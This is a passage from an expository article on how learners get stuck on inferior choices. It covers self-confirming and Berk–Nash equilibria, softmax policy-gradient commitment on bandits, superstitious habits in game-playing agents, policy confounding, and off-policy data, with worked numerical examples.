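In their example, a peasant can eat his seed corn, for a payoff of 1, or plant it and harvest 4 units. A dictator takes 1 unit in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, which is half the time. Planting gives the peasant 1.5 units on average, so he plants, and the dictator collects an average of 2.5. An adviser studies the records and finds that low taxes bring in 1 unit and high taxes bring in 4, so he recommends high taxes all the time. The peasant then eats his corn, revenue drops to zero, and the dictator learns that the advice was wrong.

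A policy maker who wrongly rejects a good policy gets no such correction. Suppose a central bank values low unemployment at 2 points and low inflation at 1. Unemployment will be low whatever the bank does, so choosing low inflation would give it 3 points. But the bank believes that low inflation causes high unemployment, which would leave it with only 1 point. It therefore chooses high inflation, gets 2 points, and never learns that unemployment would have stayed low with low inflation.

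Fudenberg and Levine adapted this example from work by Sargent, Williams and Zha, who don't think a self-confirming mistake adequately explains American inflation. They argue that inflation's rise in the 1970s and fall in the 1980s fit better with a model in which policy makers' beliefs change as data accumulate.

A few experiments can also strengthen a false belief. Suppose two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor, and each country's total welfare is 3. If both stopped, the investor would still come and each country's welfare would be 4. Occasionally only one country refuses, so all the investment goes to the other and the one that refused gets 0. An international agency that sets policy for both could conclude from these cases that refusing is disastrous. Only a joint refusal would show that this is false, and if each country refused independently a tenth of the time,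 both would refuse in one period out of a hundred on average.

To compare the two kinds of mistake, Fudenberg and Levine simulated a rational policy maker choosing between an old policy that always pays 0 and a new one that pays 1 or −1. They measured learning effectiveness, the share of discounted time the policy maker spends on the better policy. In the table, each row compares opposite mistakes of the same size:

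| Size of true mean | Size of expected mean, with the wrong sign | Discount factor | Bad new policy looks good | Good new policy looks bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

A policy maker who overrates a bad policy always corrects the mistake, but gets worse results while learning. One who underrates a good policy either never tries it or tries it and often does very well, because the policy being tested is also the better one. In the fourth row, a prior with the weight of only one success and three failures is pessimistic enough to prevent a trial.

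### When every available model is wrong

The accuser could have learned the truth about the river, because his prior beliefs allowed for it. The greedy learner with a decoy also had the true model among those it considered. Other learners have a misspecified model, meaning that they consider only false models, and they may misread even the results of the actions they take.

Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, review the theory of such learners. Its main concept is Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the learner's actions are optimal given its beliefs and its beliefs include only the models that best fit the results of those actions. A best-fitting model θ minimizes

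Σ σ(a) × KL(a, θ)

where σ(a) is how often the learner takes action a. The term KL(a, θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true results of that action and the model's prediction. Actions the learner never takes have a weight of zero, so a model can be completely wrong about them at no cost. Esponda and Pouzo's original paper, *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), proves that if the learner's models include the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming.

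One example in their review is an overconfident worker. Her output is (ability + effort) × return, plus random noise. She knows her effort and tries to learn the return, but she is certain that her ability is 2 when it is really 1. Suppose the true return is 2 and her payoff is her output minus half the square of her effort, so the optimal effort equals the return.

If she starts with the best effort, 2, her average output is (1 + 2) × 2 = 6. Since she thinks her ability is 2, she concludes that the return must be 6/4 = 1.5 and reduces her effort to 1.5. Her average output falls to 5, which she attributes to a return of 5/3.5, or about 1.43. She keeps reducing her effort until it settles at about 1.41. At that effort, she predicts an average output of 4.83 and gets it, but her payoff net of effort is 3.83 instead of the 4 she would get with an effort of 2.

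At any effort e, she infers a return of 2(1 + e)/(2 + e), which is always below the true return of 2. Exploring a wider range of efforts can bring her estimate closer to 2, but she can't reach it while she remains certain about her ability.

Another example is a monopolist who never settles on a price. She can charge 2, which sells 34 units on average, or 10, which sells only 2. She should always charge 2, which earns 68 on average instead of 20. But she assumes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values, α = 42 and β = 4, are outside these ranges.

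After charging 2 for a long time, she settles on α = 40 and β = 3. This model predicts that she would sell 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so she raises her price. After charging 10 for long enough, she concludes that the lower price would earn at least 53, so she goes back to 2. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, she charges 10 in one round out of 36. She expects to sell 6.7 units at that price but sells an average of 2. She keeps returning to it, despite having enough evidence to choose correctly, because none of her models can represent that evidence.

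A Bayesian learner can't escape a self-confirming equilibrium by doubting its models. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note in *Which Misspecifications Persist* that a purely Bayesian agent never assigns positive probability to a process its prior excludes.

Some mistaken actions also stay stable despite bad luck. Esponda and Pouzo explain that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, this happens exactly when the action is the only best choice under every belief over the models that best fit the outcomes it produces. Taking the action then produces data that usually keep the learner's beliefs where they are. This is true even of patient learners, because near such an equilibrium the expected benefit of experimenting is too small to outweigh the immediate loss.

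### Where the comparison with reinforcement learning breaks down

These players most closely resemble reinforcement learners that build a model of their environment and plan with it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a Berk–Nash equilibrium as a policy and a belief that match, and names posterior sampling, which includes Thompson sampling, as the counterpart for a learner whose models include the true one. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) applies the concept to problems with many successive situations.

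Many reinforcement learners, including SARSA and Q-learning, have no such model. Fudenberg and Levine note that learners who track only the reward of each action can behave much like players with explicit beliefs. But a player with explicit beliefs can correct a mistake by reasoning. If Player 2 knew Player 3's payoffs, she could work out that he prefers 2 points to 1 and would pass. A learner that only averages its own rewards would have to try passing to find out.

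The players in the theory also experiment only when they expect it to be worthwhile, whereas epsilon-greedy explores at random, which can work better here. If suspects and accusers each make the unusual choice 5 percent of the time, a false accusation occurs in 0.25 percent of rounds, or about 2,500 times in a million. Fudenberg and Levine point out that when play reaches every situation in a constant share of rounds, learning leads to an outcome without superstitions of this kind. Accusers would learn that lying benefits them, even though a rational accuser might never have tried it.

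This advantage depends on how exploration fades. If both players make the unusual choice with probability 1/t in round t, a false accusation has probability 1/t². These probabilities sum to about 1.6, so accusers make fewer than two false accusations on average, however long the game lasts. If each player's exploration rate instead depends on how many turns that player has had, as in the schedule ε = c/n, false accusations never stop completely. Even then, if c = 1 and ε is the chance of the unusual choice, accusers would make only about three in the first million rounds.

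## Policy-gradient learners that commit to an inferior action

The greedy diner and the Babylonian accuser both chose by comparing what they expected from each action. A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, making actions followed by more reward more likely, and doesn't need such expectations. Developers use these methods to train large neural networks, including language models. On a bandit, the simplest version always finds the best arm eventually, but it can spend millions of rounds on a worse one first. A version that should be faster can stay on the worse arm permanently.

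### The softmax policy and its update

The learner stores a number θ(a), called a logit, for each arm a. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (e^θ(1) + … + e^θ(K))

The probability of pulling each arm depends only on the differences between logits. If two arms have equal logits, the learner is equally likely to pull either. If arm B's logit is 6.9 lower than arm A's, the learner pulls B about once in 1,000 rounds.

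After pulling arm a and receiving a reward R, the learner updates every logit:

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η × (1 − π(a)) × R

θ(b) ← θ(b) − η × π(b) × R, for every other arm b

The learning rate η sets the size of the change, as the step size did for the diner. A positive reward raises the logit of the pulled arm and lowers the others, much as food strengthened whatever the pigeon had just done in the two-action model. But the learner pulls each arm with its own probability, and averaging over those pulls gives an expected change in θ(a) of

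η × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the arm's mean reward and r̄ is the mean reward of the current policy. An arm therefore tends to gain if it is better than the policy's average. These expected changes follow the gradient, the direction in which the policy's mean reward rises fastest.

Because of the factor π(a), the learner is slow to correct mistakes about arms it rarely pulls. Suppose again that A's mean reward is 0.4 and B's is 0.8. When the learner pulls both equally often, the expected change in B's logit is 0.5 × 0.2 × η = 0.1η. When it pulls B only 1 percent of the time, the expected change is 0.01 × 0.396 × η, or about 0.004η, even though B's mean reward is now further above the policy's average reward.

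### A faster update that can fail permanently

The natural policy gradient removes this factor. If the update used every arm's true mean reward, it would add η × r(a) to each logit, and B would gain on A by the same amount in every round, however small B's probability. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that in this case the gap between the policy's mean reward and the best arm's shrinks exponentially. Under the plain update, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds.

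A real learner receives only the reward of the arm it pulls. To get the same change on average, it adds η × R/π(a) to that arm's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. The same reward therefore raises the logit of a rarely pulled arm by more. But the pulled arm's logit still rises by at least η × R when its probability is close to 1, whereas the plain update shrinks there because it contains the factor 1 − π(a).

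Mei and colleagues measure this difference with the committal rate. Suppose the learner pulls arm a in every round, and let π_t(a) be the arm's probability after t pulls. The committal rate is the upper limit of the values α for which

t^α × (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows. The plain update has a committal rate of 1, because the combined probability of the other arms falls like 1/t. For the natural gradient this probability falls exponentially, so the rate is infinite. If the rate for any inferior arm is above 1, the learner can't be certain of finding the best one.

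The probability of pulling one arm forever is the product of the probabilities of pulling it in each round. This product is zero if the other arms' probabilities, summed over all rounds, add up to infinity, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, and positive if the sum is finite.

For example, suppose A always pays 0.4 and B always pays 0.8, both start at probability one half, and η is 1. If a natural-gradient learner pulls A first, A's probability rises to 0.69. Two more pulls of A raise it to 0.80 and then 0.87. Multiplying A's probabilities over all rounds gives an 18 percent chance that the learner never tries B. After 100 straight pulls of A, B's probability is below one in 10¹⁷, compared with about 1.3 percent under the plain update.

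An early run of pulls of A is enough to trap the learner, even though neither arm gave a misleading reward. This happens because the learner, like the pigeon in the two-action model, never compares the two actions.

Mei and colleagues assume positive rewards without noise, and they call the lack of noise a significant limitation. Under this assumption, they prove a trade-off between speed and certainty. An algorithm that reaches the best arm with probability 1 can't also have a positive chance of settling on a single arm faster than 1/t. The theorem applies to algorithms that commit to the best arm no faster than to at least one other arm. It also requires that pulling the best arm every time raises its probability at least as much as any other sequence of pulls would.

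Running several copies and keeping the best one makes failure less likely. If four copies each independently have a 20 percent chance of failing, all four fail 0.16 percent of the time. Researchers often interpret TRPO and PPO as forms of natural policy gradient, and Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why the two algorithms' results vary so much between random seeds. This explanation is plausible, but the theorems do not cover PPO's limits on each update.

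### How the baseline changes commitment

Developers usually subtract a number called a baseline from the reward, so that the update uses R − b instead of R. This leaves the expected update unchanged, because lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't alter r(a) − r̄. But it can reverse the effect of an individual pull. With A paying 0.4 and B paying 0.8:

| Baseline | After a pull of A | After a pull of B |
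|---|---|---|
| 0 | A becomes more likely | B becomes more likely |
| 0.6 | B becomes more likely | B becomes more likely |
| 1 | B becomes more likely | A becomes more likely |

With a baseline of 0, each pull makes the learner more likely to choose the same arm again. A baseline of 1 has the opposite effect, so a natural-gradient learner never settles on one arm. With any baseline between 0.4 and 0.8, every pull raises the probability of choosing B, but choosing such a baseline in advance requires knowing roughly how much reward the best arm gives.

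Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the first kind of behavior committal. They ran natural policy gradient 100 times on two arms that paid 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1, so pulling the worse arm counted as a reward of 1. After 200 steps, 5, 14 or 22 percent of the runs had settled on the worse arm, with higher percentages at higher learning rates.

Chung and colleagues show that reducing the variance of updates, the usual purpose of a baseline, can be the wrong goal. In another experiment, three arms gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner initially chose them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline. The updates have the same variance with either one. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, but some runs with the lower one settled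 on the arm with reward 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline did too, because that baseline can fall below 0.7, and then each pull of the second-best arm makes that arm more likely.

Another common baseline is the policy's own mean reward, r̄. With two arms, it always lies between their rewards, so it has the same effect as the baseline of 0.6 in the table. With this baseline, all 15 of Chung and colleagues' three-armed runs reached the best arm, though convergence could be slow. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) notes that it restores the natural gradient's guarantee of finding the best arm.

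In practice, a learner has to estimate that mean. Mei, Zhong and colleagues used a running average of past rewards as the baseline in the plain update, on ten arms with noisy rewards. The baseline slowed learning when the best arm started with a probability of 2 or 3 percent. They explain that the average was close to the reward of the inferior arm that the learner mostly pulled, so a pull of the best arm raised its logit by less than it would have without a baseline. This can't be the full explanation, because pulls of inferior arms also lowered the best arm's logit by less, and the expected update was the same with or without the baseline.

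### Convergence at any learning rate

With the plain update, a learner can't get stuck permanently, at least on a bandit. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Small steps no more* that the probability of choosing the best arm almost surely converges to 1 for any constant learning rate. The result holds for noisy rewards, provided they are bounded and no two arms have the same mean reward.

The central step shows that the learner can't pull one arm forever. Suppose that from some round onward it pulls only A.

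1. The other arms' probabilities must then add up to a finite total over all rounds. If they added up to infinity, the learner would keep pulling those arms.
2. Each pull of A changes A's logit by η × (1 − π(A)) × R. Since 1 − π(A) is the combined probability of the other arms, these changes also have a finite total. The other logits change in proportion to their own probabilities, so their total changes are finite too.
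3. If every logit stays within a finite range, every probability stays above some fixed positive level. The other arms' probabilities then add up to infinity, which contradicts the first step.

The argument doesn't work for the natural gradient, because each pull of A raises its logit by at least η × R, so the total increase has no limit.

This proves only that the learner pulls at least two arms infinitely often, and both could be inferior. If it eventually stopped pulling the best arm, the policy's mean reward would eventually stay above the reward of the worst arm it keeps pulling. That arm's logit would then tend to fall and couldn't grow without limit. The best arm's logit would stay within a finite range because the learner no longer pulls it, so the ratio of the worse arm's probability to the best arm's would be bounded. But the learner could pull the worse arm forever and abandon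 the best one only if that ratio grew without limit, so it must keep pulling the best arm.

Mei, Zhong and colleagues had already proved convergence for small learning rates. They also claimed that regret grows only as log T, but *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) reports that researchers later found a small flaw in the argument. After the correction, regret probably grows as a power of log T.

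The 2025 paper tests four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The 2023 theorem would have required a learning rate below about 0.00007 here. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly approached the best arm. After a million steps, one of ten runs was still stuck near an inferior arm at a rate of 100, and three of ten were stuck at 1,000. Another run at 100 recovered after a long period with almost no progress, as the theorem predicts.

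### What the limit hides

"With probability 1" says nothing about how long the learner takes. For two arms, a simple calculation gives an estimate. Let p be the probability of the better arm and Δ the gap in mean reward. The expected update raises the better arm's logit by ηΔp(1 − p) and lowers the other's by the same amount. If the learner always made exactly this change, the number of steps it would need to get from p to one half would be about

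(o − 1/o + 2 ln o) / (2ηΔ)

where o = (1 − p)/p is the odds against the better arm. For small p, the time is roughly proportional to 1/p. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gap of 0.2:

| Starting probability of the better arm | Steps with the plain update | Steps with the natural gradient, if the learner knew both mean rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 330 | 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25,300 | 345 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 25 million | 690 |

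From 1 in 1,000, the learner loses about 5,000 points before it reaches even odds.

These figures are approximations because they replace random updates with their average. Suppose the arms pay 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner pulls the better one once in 1,000 rounds. That pull raises the better arm's logit relative to the other's by about 0.12, but the 999 pulls of the worse arm together lower it by about 0.08. Progress is the small difference between these two changes, so real runs can vary widely. But the dependence on 1/p is not just a product of the approximation. Mei, Zhong and colleagues prove that in some problems the learner makes almost no progress for a time proportional to 1/p.

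A learner that starts with equal probabilities usually avoids this delay if its learning rate is low enough. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies an approximation in which the learner updates continuously while receiving noisy rewards. For two arms with a gap of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the paper's bound on regret is about 65 points over a million rounds. The bound requires a learning rate below the gap. However, earlier training or a few unlucky pulls at a high learning rate can leave the better arm with a far lower probability.

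### When other arms get in the way

The expected update always favors the better of two arms, but with three arms it can push the learner toward an inferior one, even when it is computed from the true mean rewards. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent. The policy's mean reward is then 0.149, so the logits of both good arms rise. The second arm's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best arm's because the second arm is five times as likely to be chosen. The policy therefore moves toward the second arm first and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape.

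The bad arm prolongs the problem because, as long as the learner sometimes pulls it, the policy's mean reward can stay below 0.9, which makes the second arm look better than average. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. Their alternative update gives little weight to rare arms that are worse than average and, in its most extreme form, ignores every below-average arm. They prove that the time to leave the neighborhood of an inferior arm then depends on the logarithm of the starting odds, instead of growing exponentially in the worst case.

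The proofs assume exact gradients, but a learner that relies on samples would still have to wait until it pulled the best arm. They also assume a separate logit for every action, whereas a neural network's parameters affect many actions at once. Mei and Osband construct a case with shared parameters in which their update settles on an inferior policy. In a test with a small network that classified handwritten digits, however, their update recovered from bad starts faster than the plain update did.

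Adding many bad arms can also leave it to chance which of two similar good arms the learner commits to. Lattimore considers two good arms with almost equal mean rewards and many much worse ones. The learner quickly moves probability away from the bad arms, but the two good ones do not gain equally. Unless the learning rate is very small, of the order of Δ², the process "picks a winner" at random. By the time the bad arms have almost no probability left, one good arm has nearly all of it, and it may be the slightly worse one.

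The learner then escapes slowly, as in the two-armed calculation. Lattimore proves that its regret grows linearly over a period that can be exponentially long in the number of arms. This is consistent with eventual convergence, because the period is finite for any given number of arms. He believes, but does not prove, that his continuous version closely approximates the ordinary algorithm.

If the two good arms are exactly equal, it doesn't matter which one the learner comes to prefer. Mei, Zhong and colleagues show that when there is also a worse arm, the expected update increases the lead of whichever good arm is already more likely. They expect the same to happen when the learner works from samples, but have not proved it. The resulting preference would be arbitrary and harmless, like a pigeon's choice between turning and bobbing.

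### Habits in deceptive games

In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues looked for such failures in video games. They used A2C, an actor-critic method that combines a policy (the actor) with an estimate of how much reward to expect from each situation (the critic), which supplies the baseline. They trained five copies for five million frames on each of four small games that they had designed to mislead players, and compared the results with those of six planning programs that could simulate future moves.

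- *DeceptiCoins.* A few nearby coins lead into a path that closes off a richer one. The agent usually took the better path on the two smaller levels, but on the largest it scored 2 points, against 4 for the best planner.
- *WaferThinMints.* Each of the first nine mints is worth a point, but the tenth kills the player and costs 20 points. The agent averaged −6.2, though its training had not finished converging.
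- *Flower.* Flowers grow from 0 to 10 points if the player leaves them alone. As the agent got faster at collecting them, they had less time to grow and its score fell.
- *Invest.* The player gives points to a banker and gets more back after a delay. The agent averaged 70 points, and the best planner averaged 190.

Bontrager and colleagues call the agent's behavior in *Invest* "superstitions". All five copies collected the coins on the board, gave 3 points to the green banker, and ran to a corner on the far right. They waited there until the banker returned with 5 points, then ran back and invested again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting next to the banker would have let them reinvest sooner.

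Bontrager and colleagues assume that the agent wandered off after an early investment and happened to be in the corner when the reward arrived. They also suggest that the agent used the run to time the banker's delay, since the two took about equally long. They did not test either explanation. All five copies ran to the far right, so a shared cause such as the length of the run seems likely, though the choice between top and bottom looks more like an accident.

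The run to the corner, like the diner's walk round the block, was a superstition that lowered the agent's return, so the policy was also self-confirming if the agent had stopped trying anything else. Its treatment of the other bankers is closer to the diner's mistake. Before training, it moved randomly, invested with all three and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid the immediate cost of investing, and gave up the blue banker, then the red, then the green. It later returned only to the green banker, although the red one offered the best return overall.

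These results are early evidence that a deep reinforcement-learning agent can keep a habit that lowers its reward, but they don't show which part of the algorithm caused it. A year later, Chung and colleagues ran a more controlled test, varying only the baseline. Their learner moved through four rooms on a 10 × 10 grid. Two nearby rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room had one worth 1. The researchers used natural policy gradient, gave the learner the exact value of each action it took, and averaged 50 runs for each baseline.

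With lower baselines, the learner's policy entropy (how spread out its choices are) fell faster, and it more often got stuck on a poor route. With the lowest baseline, 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, it ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned more reward but never fully settled on the best route. The failures occurred even when the learner received exact values, because it received them only for actions it still took. Chung and colleagues attribute the problem to on-policy sampling, in which a bad update also worsens the data for the next one. For bandits, they prove that natural policy gradient finds the best arm if a separate policy chooses the actions and keeps trying every arm often enough.

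## Habits learned on a narrow set of trajectories and the use of off-policy data

The agent that ran to the corner in *Invest* kept a habit that lowered its score, but an agent can also pick up a bad habit while getting the highest possible score. Once it takes the same route every time, anything it always sees on that route predicts reward as well as the real cause does, and its neural network may come to rely on the wrong predictor. This doesn't lower the agent's score until something pushes it off the route.

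Off-policy data can prevent such habits. But a network trained only on data from another policy makes different errors, and the usual protection against them tends to make the new policy avoid whatever the earlier one avoided.

### A cue that stands in for the cause

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2024), in *Bad Habits*, call this effect policy confounding. Their main example is a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same color at the far end. The right goal gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives −1, and every step gives −0.1. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of recent observations, so the signal is still available later.

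Early in training, the agent needs the signal to choose a goal. Eventually it settles on one route for each color, going up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one. From then on, it is on the upper path only when the signal was green, so it can choose the goal from its location alone.

Suppose a half-trained agent still strays from one path to the other in 5 of every 100 episodes. If it goes by location alone, it picks the wrong goal in those five and receives a reward of -1 instead of 1, so ignoring the signal lowers its average reward by 0.1 per episode. Once it stops straying, ignoring the signal no longer lowers its reward, and training no longer favors using it. This doesn't explain why the network stops using the signal, but Suau and colleagues suggest that it may forget because many copies of the same few trajectories now fill its training data.

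Their definition compares two ways of arriving in a situation. Let Φ(s) be the part of situation s that the network uses, which here is the location. Policy π confounds this representation if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for predictions of what happens next. The left side is the reward in those situations that match Φ(s) and that the policy actually reaches. The "do" on the right side is notation from the study of causes, and means that something other than the policy puts the agent there, so that every situation matching Φ(s) is possible. At the green goal, the left side is 1, because an agent that follows its policy gets there only after a green signal. The right side is 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

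Players in a self-confirming equilibrium also hold beliefs that are correct only along the path of play. But this agent's policy is already the best one for the maze it trained in, so its habit is harmless until conditions change.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in a maze with PPO, an on-policy method, and tested them at intervals both in that maze and in a version with an icy patch in the middle. The ice changed the agents' routes by making them slip from one path to the other, but all the resulting routes were possible in the original maze. Averaged over ten runs, performance in the icy maze first rose along with performance in the original, then fell as the agents committed to their routes.

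They also tested whether the network was using the signal's color by feeding it the same observations twice, once with the color switched, and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the agents had learned the real cause, and the switch made a large difference in the last cell before the goal. After 100,000 steps, they had lost it, and the switch made a difference only at the start.

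Two other small environments gave similar results. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other, but it can't see whether it has the key. If it starts near the door, it behaves as though it already had the key. Policy confounding can also occur without hidden information. In Diversion, the agent sees both its row and its column, but it learns to ignore the row because its usual route never leaves the top one. A diversion sign then forces it into the bottom row.

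The problem requires a learner that generalizes, because one that keeps a separate table entry for every situation can't confuse two of them. Suau and colleagues built their environments to expose the problem and leave open how common it is in realistic ones, but they cite earlier findings in larger environments, including game-playing agents that used background clouds or the game timer as cues for choosing actions.

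### What broader experience changed

Suau and colleagues compared PPO with DQN, an off-policy method that learns action values with a neural network. DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience that discards the oldest entries first.

| Agent | Performance when forced off its usual route |
|---|---|
| PPO | Rises at first, then falls as the agent settles on a route |
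| DQN, buffer of 100,000 experiences | Stays at the best possible level |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 experiences | Falls after the early exploration |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000, with 10 percent exploration | Holds up in Frozen T-Maze and improves in Diversion, but not in Key2Door |
| PPO, with random actions overriding 20 percent of its choices | Holds up in Frozen T-Maze and improves in Diversion, but not in Key2Door |

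The two buffer sizes gave different results because the agent explored only early in training. DQN began with entirely random actions and stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, a buffer of 10,000 experiences contains nothing from that period, whereas a buffer of 100,000 starts to lose those experiences only after step 100,000. The larger buffer may therefore postpone the habit instead of preventing it, and a long enough run would need a larger buffer or continued exploration to avoid it.

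Random actions probably failed in Key2Door because they rarely put the agent in the informative situation of being near the door without the key. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures for a slightly different version of the corridor. An agent that made the right move 80 percent of the time lacked the key on only 0.3 percent of its visits to the last cell. Even an agent that moved completely at random lacked it on only 17 percent of its visits there.

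The same paper reports that an on-policy learner can partly avoid the habit if it trains on advantages. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value that the current policy gets from that situation, so subtracting this average works much like the mean-reward baseline for bandits. If the network can tell situations apart only by location, the average mixes visits with the key and visits without it. Out of 1,000 visits to the last cell by an agent that moves at random, these are the ones on which it steps right, toward the door:

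| Step right from the last cell | Visits | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 416 | 1 | 0.305 |
| Without the key | 84 | 0 | −0.695 |

If the update uses the value, a pointless step right without the key changes nothing because its value is zero, so the network learns only that going right from this cell is good. If the update uses the advantage, each pointless step discourages going right more than twice as strongly as each successful step encourages it. This pushes the network to distinguish going right with the key from going right without it.

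In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well on and off their usual route, while those trained on values failed when off it. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, because PPO normally uses advantages. Suau attributes the discrepancy to most versions of PPO also rescaling the advantages within each batch of data. In his tests, this rescaling removed the benefit of using advantages in Key2Door. Larger batches helped agents trained on values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze.

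In Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained with advantages also kept using many routes, while the others settled on one for each color, so part of the benefit there may have come from more varied experience. Suau claims only that advantages can reduce policy confounding, and draws no conclusions about more complex environments.

### Replay, demonstrations and logged trials

Different kinds of off-policy data can correct different mistakes.

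A replay buffer can keep a network from forgetting what the agent once tried, such as wandering between the two paths, and developers sometimes reuse a language model's earlier answers for similar reasons. But the buffer contains nothing about actions the agent never took. If the greedy bandit learner pulled arm B once and got nothing, replaying that unlucky pull a thousand times adds no new evidence about the arm.

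Demonstrations, which are records of what a person or another program did, can show the agent an action it has stopped taking. But demonstrators are usually experts, who seldom make mistakes, so their records contain little about how to recover from them.

For judging a neglected action, the best source is a log from a system that sometimes chose at random and recorded the probability of each choice. Suppose a log covers many rounds of the familiar two-armed bandit, and that in each round the logging system pulled B with probability 0.05 and A otherwise. B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Importance weighting estimates how much a learner would earn if it always pulled B:

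estimate = (1/N) × sum of (reward / 0.05) over the rounds with B

Here N is the number of rounds in the whole log. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies each reward by 20, which makes up for the 19 out of 20 rounds in which the system pulled A. The estimate is right on average, since 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8.

It is also noisy. Each round contributes 20 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, so the variance of one round's contribution is

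0.04 × 20² − 0.8² = 15.36

The standard error, or typical size of the estimate's error, is √(15.36/N). Reducing it to 0.05 requires 15.36/0.05², or about 6,100, logged rounds.

Simply averaging the rewards from the B rounds takes far less data. Each reward has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so a standard error of 0.05 requires 0.16/0.05² = 64 pulls of B, which is how many a log of about 1,280 rounds contains.

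The weighted estimate needs more data because it is sensitive to how often the system happens to pull B. In 1,000 rounds, the system pulls B about 50 times on average, but it might pull B 60 times and get 48 rewards. The simple average is then 48/60 = 0.8, whereas the weighted estimate is 48 × 20/1,000 = 0.96.

Weighting is worth the extra noise when the logging system's choices depended on the situation. Suppose half of the rounds take place in the morning, when B gives a reward with probability 0.9, and half in the evening, when the probability is 0.7. If the system pulled B in 9 percent of morning rounds and 1 percent of evening rounds, most B rounds come from the morning, and their simple average is about 0.88. Weighting morning rewards by 1/0.09 and evening rewards by 1/0.01 brings the estimate back to 0.8. An analyst could instead average each kind of round separately when there are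 only two, but this is impractical with thousands of kinds.

For sequences of actions, the weights multiply. If a policy makes ten choices, and the policy that produced the log had a 0.05 probability of making each one, an episode that matches all ten gets a weight of 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, and the log almost certainly contains no such episode. Importance weighting therefore works best for short sequences, or for policies similar to the one that produced the log.

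If action B never appears in the log, reweighting cannot help, because the weight would be 1 divided by zero and there would be no rewards from B to multiply by it. The log would be the same whether B's reward were 0.8 or 0.1.

A learner that normally pulls A can gather the missing evidence about B without losing much reward. If B gave no reward, trying it 64 times would lose the learner about 26 points, compared with the 400 it loses over 1,000 rounds by staying stuck on A.

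### One policy to explore and another to exploit

As with the combination lock, occasional random actions rarely take an agent to situations many steps from its usual path. Even if a policy-gradient learner has good data from those situations, it learns little from the data, because the size of its update in each situation is proportional to how often the current policy goes there.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, replace this visit frequency with a weight d(s) that the designer can choose. They prove that the policy's value is guaranteed to reach the best possible level exactly when, for every situation s,

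Σ η_t × d_t(s) = ∞

where η_t is the learning rate at step t. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations, a separate set of parameters for each, and exact knowledge of the current policy's action values.

The argument that this condition is sufficient has three steps:

1. Every update leaves the policy's value at least as high as before. Since the value can't exceed the best possible one, it must approach some limit.
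2. Suppose that at this limit some situation still has an action that is better than what the policy does there. Each update then improves the policy in that situation by at least a fixed multiple of η_t × d_t(s).
3. If these weights add up to infinity, so do the improvements, which contradicts the existence of a limit.

The condition is also necessary. If the weights for some situation have a finite total, the differences in reward can be so small that the updates add up to too little for learning to succeed. On-policy learning violates the condition when the policy abandons part of the environment too quickly. Likewise, the false accusations in the river game had a finite total when both players' exploration faded too fast.

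The clearest demonstration uses a chain of situations. At each one, the agent can quit for a small reward or move on. Reaching the end gives a reward of 1, and quitting at the start gives a fraction β of that reward's discounted value. In a chain of ten situations, an agent that chooses at random reaches the end only once in 512 attempts on average. If it moves on from the start, it will most likely quit a step or two later, and a delayed reward is worth less. Quitting at once therefore looks better, and as the agent learns to do that, it visits the rest of the chain less and less.

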